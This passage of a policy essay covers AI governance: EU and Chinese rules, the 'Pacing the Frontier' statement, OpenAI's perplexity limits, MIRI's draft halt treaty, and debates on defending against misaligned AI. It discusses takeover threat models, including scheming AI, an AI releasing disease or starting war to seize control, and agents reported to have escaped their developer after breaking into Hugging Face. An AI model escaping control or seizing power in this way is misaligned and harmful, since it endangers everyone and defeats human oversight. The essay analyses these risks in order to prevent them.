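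The European Union's AI Act is stricter. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then assess and reduce the risk, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. But the Act applies to models that companies put on the European market, so a developer that serves only other countries, or keeps its most dangerous model for its own research, may largely escape it.

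Since 2023 China has required companies to register generative AI services and pass a security assessment before offering them to the public. Unlike the United States, China therefore has officials who can block a model's launch, but they use this power mostly to censor political and other forbidden content. A national safety framework from 2025 lists loss of human control among the dangers of AI, but it is only guidance. The assessments also apply to services offered to the public, and a scheming AI could do harm before its developer released it.

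All these rules could become tougher, but regulators can only require precautions that somebody knows how to take. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who believes that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring" well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. In the earlier example, bringing the careless developer up to the others' standard cut the total risk from 23.9% to 5.9%, because the others had a risk of only 1% each. If they had a risk of 10% each, the same rule would cut the total only from 52.8% to 46.9%.

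Better methods could help more. If somebody published a technique that halved the risk for all six developers after the rule had brought them to 10%, the total risk would fall from 46.9% to 26.5%. A published technique can also reach developers that no regulator can. But developers have to want to use it, and a company in a close race may not if it makes the company's AI much slower or more expensive.

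Rules are therefore most promising for failures that careful companies already know how to prevent, such as theft of model weights and some kinds of misuse, and much less promising against scheming. Rules also have a weakest link, the country with the loosest ones, because a developer there can ignore everyone else's. OpenAI has proposed two partial remedies. In May 2026 it backed a global AI body led by the United States with China as a member, as The Express Tribune reported in *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026). In September it called for common measurements and shared procedures for reporting incidents in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*.

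### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

If nobody knows how to make the next generation of AI safe, developers could agree to delay it. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". A copy of the list saved that day has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous (akrolsmir, 2026). By the start of August the list had 1,324, including Pachocki and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence (Willison, 2026).

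The signatories asked the American government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary, as Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They did not ask anybody to slow down yet. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that they acknowledged that slowing down alone was not viable for any laboratory. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording and that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials.

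The request is easy to criticise as too weak, because it sets no limit, commits no employer to anything and leaves open what would make a slowdown necessary. OpenAI also helped to write a petition asking the government to solve a problem that OpenAI is helping to cause. An agreement among the signatories' employers might also leave out the developers who matter most to the weakest-link claim. Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026) lists ten of the companies, none of them Chinese.

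But tools for checking compliance take time to develop, so it makes sense to start work on them before anyone has agreed to stop. The statement also suggests that many employees of the other developers want to be stopped, as long as their competitors have to stop too. This is evidence against Yudkowsky's assumption in "AGI Ruin" that those developers do not want to be stopped.

### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

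In November 2026 OpenAI suggested how developers might set such limits. Pachocki began on 22 November by proposing common ceilings based partly on perplexity, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Suppose a text has N words, and p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities that the model gave to the words that actually came next. (Real models predict tokens, which are often parts of words.) Then

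perplexity = (1/p₁ × 1/p₂ × … × 1/p_N)^(1/N)

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. A better model has a lower perplexity.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, added two principles on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Developers should agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, and they can loosen these limits as safety methods and human abilities improve. A developer should also have to show sufficient safeguards before crossing each threshold. The first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

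Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the post does not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Downes (2026), in a commentary also called *People must remain in control of the future*, considers the post a fancy way of saying there are no limits. Downes is right about the present proposal, which could not restrain a developer that ignored it. Agreement on how to measure progress would still help a government that wanted to impose a limit later.

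A limit on perplexity has one clear advantage over a cap on computing operations. Perplexity measures the result of training, so better algorithms do not loosen the limit as they loosen the cap. An employee of the research group METR made a similar point in a reaction collected in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026).

However, perplexity covers only pretraining. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that OpenAI's scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, because nearly all the progress came from later stages of training. A limit set at GPT-4's score would have allowed most of that progress. Scores also depend on how a developer splits text into tokens and which text it tests on, so companies are hard to compare. Yudkowsky adds that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which score. Regulators would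 therefore have to guess where the danger begins.

Developers would also have to accept the same guess. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicts that OpenAI will soon discover how hard this is. Landymore's (2026) *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* reports that Amodei called for a "speed limit" on the day he announced Anthropic's delay. But Anthropic has said it prefers tests of what models can do to a measure like perplexity.

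### MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI's draft treaty of November 2025 covers the enforcement that OpenAI leaves out. Scher and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while people kept using existing AI. The treaty has these main limits.

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training a model with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
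| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Only with approval, monitoring and methods from an approved list |
| Training with fewer than 10²² operations | Allowed without approval |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty | Banned above 10²³ operations |
| Owning a cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips | Only in a monitored facility |

The treaty would ban training above a computing limit set at a tenth of the European threshold and a hundredth of California's. DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, used about four times that limit. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous AI, and setting it too high could be disastrous.

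The chip limit makes the training limit enforceable. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take two years to perform 10²⁴ operations at their full theoretical speed, and about four years at half speed, which is more realistic. At half speed, 64 chips could finish the same run in a year, and about 6,400 chips, costing about $200 million, could finish a run a hundred times as large in the same time.

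A hidden site could therefore be fairly small, so inspectors would need to know where nearly all the world's AI chips were. Scher and colleagues would combine sales records, mandatory reporting, intelligence, electricity data, surprise inspections and whistleblowers. Tracking only new chips would not be enough, even if they soon outnumbered the old ones, because the danger depends on the number of untracked chips, not their share of the total.

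Inspectors would then check whether the chips were training new models or only running existing ones. At first, the inspectors would need continuous physical access. Later, tamper-resistant mechanisms in the chips might do some of this checking, which would permit more uses with fewer inspections. These mechanisms are still at an early stage.

The treaty would also restrict research, which its drafters dislike but consider necessary. They cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given ability by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years. Anyone could then train it without approval, using sixteen chips at half speed for about two weeks. A sudden discovery could lower the requirement even faster. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, delivered roughly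 two years' worth of this progress at once.

Research is harder to monitor than chips, because a few people can work on an idea with very little equipment. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so governments could interview them, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. The treaty would exempt safe, specialised AI such as self-driving cars. Its own weakest link may therefore be a small team with a good idea, especially if the idea needs few chips.

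The coalition would first restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to countries that refused to join. It would then turn to diplomacy and sanctions, after which its members could take other measures to disrupt a project working towards superintelligence. Under the treaty, anyone who broke its limits without authorisation would be presumed to be trying to build superintelligence. The halt could end after researchers had shown for years that they could solve alignment problems, and governments might then allow one monitored international project.

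The drafters thought the treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at the time of writing, but saw no political will to do so. They also warned that waiting would make it less effective. The treaty controls training, so it works best if nobody has yet trained an AI that could cause a catastrophe or automate much of AI research. Once someone has, governments would also have to control who runs such models, which is more intrusive. By August 2026 Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, so limits on training alone may soon stop being enough.

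### Why Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a halt to a pivotal act

In 2022 Yudkowsky argued that the first developers with AGI had to use it to stop everyone else. In the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, call for an international ban. They argue that anyone who builds superintelligence with anything like present methods will lose control of it, however careful they are, and Yudkowsky is no more optimistic about careless developers than he was. A pivotal act requires an AI powerful enough to stop all other developers, and they think nobody is on course to control one. A ban doesn't require such an AI, because inspectors, customs officers and, if those fail, soldiers would enforce it.

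A failed halt is also less dangerous than a failed pivotal act. If the risk of catastrophe is 95% without either, and a halt has a 10% chance of holding until researchers solve alignment, attempting the halt lowers the risk to 85.5%. If the AI built for a pivotal act has a 99% chance of causing the catastrophe, attempting the act raises the risk to at least 99%.

Someone more optimistic about alignment gets the opposite result. If ordinary development carried a 23.9% risk, the same halt would lower it only to 21.5%, while a pivotal act that was certain to stop the others and had a 5% chance of going wrong would lower it to 5%. Neither calculation includes harm caused by the attempt itself, such as a war. That omission favours the pivotal act, because a laboratory preparing to attack its rivals would probably alarm other people more than a government negotiating a treaty.

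Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that a ban would be harsh. They suggest making it illegal to own more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring, half the number the draft treaty allows. They also accept that governments must be willing to destroy an illegal data centre if nothing else works, even if it belongs to a nuclear power.

### How much force a halt needs

A halt and a single project both need somebody who can find a forbidden data centre anywhere and shut it down, so arguing for a halt means accepting much of step 5 of the weakest-link argument. The two differ mainly in who would hold that power and what else they could do with it.

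Under the draft treaty, the United States and China would be the first members of an executive council. Both would have to agree to any new action, and either could veto decisions by the coalition's technical staff. Neither would gain a superintelligence it could use to dominate the other. The coalition would be strong enough to stop a third country, but it would act through its members' existing courts, customs services and armies. If the two governments fell out, the arrangement would probably collapse, whereas a dictator with a decisive strategic advantage might stay in power.

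The vetoes also weaken enforcement. The council has to approve surprise inspections, so if the consensus rule covers inspections of its own members, either government could block inspections of its own sites. The other would then have to rely on its spies and satellites. A treaty without this veto would be more reliable, but both governments would have to give up more control.

For everyone else, the coalition would look much more like a central authority. An Indian or Brazilian company that wanted to train a large model would need permission from a body dominated by two foreign governments. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that rulers could misuse the tracking of chips and researchers, but argue that the present course is worse, because an aligned superintelligence in a private company might leave one to ten people in control of the world's most powerful technology. They suggest safeguards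 including narrow legal powers and openness about how officials use them.

How soon the coalition would need to use force depends on who joins. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause alone would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A halt by both countries might gain a couple of years before another developer caught up. The two governments could use that time to offer other countries security guarantees and access to AI in return for joining, before they had to threaten anyone. Persuading even a few of the next most capable developers would help, since the time gained depends on the most capable one still outside.

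The amount of force needed also depends on what happens to existing chips. The draft lets monitored data centres keep running, so people would keep present AI services. But a government that left the treaty could turn its data centres back to training immediately, and others would have little time to respond. If the coalition dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild, so nobody would have to strike in a hurry. Dismantling them would cost much more and be harder to agree on.

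The drafters expect governments to adopt the treaty's measures gradually. They would begin with transparency and measures to build confidence between countries, and add restrictions as political support grew. Laws that make developers report training runs and incidents could supply some of the information that a later halt would need, so ordinary regulation and the treaty partly complement each other.

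### Surviving one developer's failure

Standards and a halt are both meant to prevent the worst developer from failing, while defence is planned on the assumption that somebody will fail. In "The Strategy-Stealing Assumption" (2019), Christiano gives a general reason to think this might be survivable. He considers the assumption that, for any strategy a misaligned AI could use to gain influence over the long-term future, people with similar resources and aligned AI could use an analogous one. He means flexible influence, which people could use for whatever they later decided was best.

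The name comes from game theory, where John Nash used a similar argument to show that the first player can always win the board game Hex. Applied to AI, it means that if people with aligned AI start with 99% of the world's computers, factories and money, they should end up with roughly 99% of the influence. A misaligned AI might invest, invent new technology or build more chips, but people could do the same on a much larger scale. In that case, everyone else could keep control of the future even if one careless developer lost control of its AI.

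Christiano does not claim that the assumption is exactly true, and much of his essay discusses how it might fail. People can copy a misaligned AI's strategy only if they have aligned AI that is about as capable. They will not have it if nobody can align AI, or if aligning AI makes it much less capable. The argument therefore works only if at least some developers build capable aligned AI and have most of the resources before the careless developer's AI escapes.

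In his 2022 essay "What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?", the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes doubts that an AGI controlled by careful developers could protect the world from an uncontrolled one. His first reason is that destroying things is often easier than protecting them. An AI that does not need people could release a disease or start a nuclear war and then take over what was left. People cannot use this strategy because they would have to survive the disease or the war themselves.

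His other main reason is that the defenders would hold themselves back. Careful people might not trust their own AGI enough to let it act freely. They would obey laws, ask permission before entering other people's computers and hesitate to do anything the public found extreme. An uncontrolled AGI would ignore these restraints. Adequate defence might require monitoring or changing systems worldwide before anyone had seen an attack, and governments rarely take such drastic measures against a danger that many voters consider science fiction.

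Byrnes argues from scenarios, and no one has tested his argument against real AGI. The world survived when the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 escaped their developer's control, but those agents were much weaker than the AGI he describes, and there is no sign that they were trying to destroy anything beyond their immediate target.

### Attacks that favour the attacker

Christiano's argument is more convincing for some kinds of conflict than for others.

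| Kind of attack | What the attacker needs | What defenders need | Who probably has the advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaining wealth and technology faster than others | More growth than everyone else | Similar AI and more resources | Defenders |
| Hacking | One flaw that nobody has repaired | Repairs to every important system | Attackers at first, perhaps defenders later |
| Engineered disease | One release that spreads | Detection, masks, clean air and vaccines for billions of people | Attackers |
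| Manipulating people | Enough people who believe or obey it | Trusted advice and ways to check claims | Unclear |

These ratings are rough judgements. Hacking is the easiest to analyse. In "How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?" (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argue that investment by both sides can favour attackers at first and defenders later. To see why, suppose a program has ten serious flaws. Attackers find each one with probability a, and defenders find and repair each one with probability b. If all these discoveries are independent, the chance that attackers have at least one usable flaw is

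1 − [1 − a(1 − b)]¹⁰

When both sides have equally good tools, so that a equals b, better tools first increase the danger and then reduce it.

| Chance that each side finds any given flaw | Chance that attackers have a usable one |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9.5% |
| 10% | 61.1% |
| 50% | 94.4% |
| 90% | 61.1% |
| 99% | 9.5% |

A head start for defenders makes a large difference in the middle of the table. If attackers find half the flaws but defenders have already repaired 90% of them, the attackers' chance falls from 94.4% to 40.1%. If defenders have repaired 99%, it falls to 4.9%. Open-weight models lag in cybersecurity, which gives companies a head start of this kind if they use it. But even after a flaw is found, hospitals, water companies and owners of old equipment may take years to install the repair, and an attacker may need to breach only the least protected of them.

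Scher and colleagues accept that defenders might eventually secure all critical computer systems, but they worry about the period before that, when AI can already attack systems that defenders haven't finished repairing. They also expect superintelligence to produce entirely new weapons, perhaps including advanced nanotechnology, and consider it overwhelmingly likely that at least one would be catastrophic and too hard to defend against.

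Disease is harder to defend against than hacking, because a software fix can reach millions of computers in a day, whereas people have to make a vaccine and give it to one person at a time. An attacker can also release several diseases at once. Governments can prepare by storing good masks, cleaning indoor air and testing sewage for new germs. These measures work against many diseases, including new ones, but they must be in place before the attack.

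Deterrence, which has helped to prevent nuclear war, may not help much either. A government that considers using biological or nuclear weapons risks retaliation against its own cities, but a misaligned AI has no cities to lose and may have hidden copies of itself that would survive any retaliation.

Defenders would also have to succeed repeatedly. If 100 independent groups each lost control of a dangerous AI, and defenders had a 99% chance of containing each one, they would contain all of them only 37% of the time. With a 99.9% chance, they would do so 90% of the time. Defence against an attack that could kill everyone can replace control over developers only if it almost never fails or if very few developers ever lose control of a dangerous AI.
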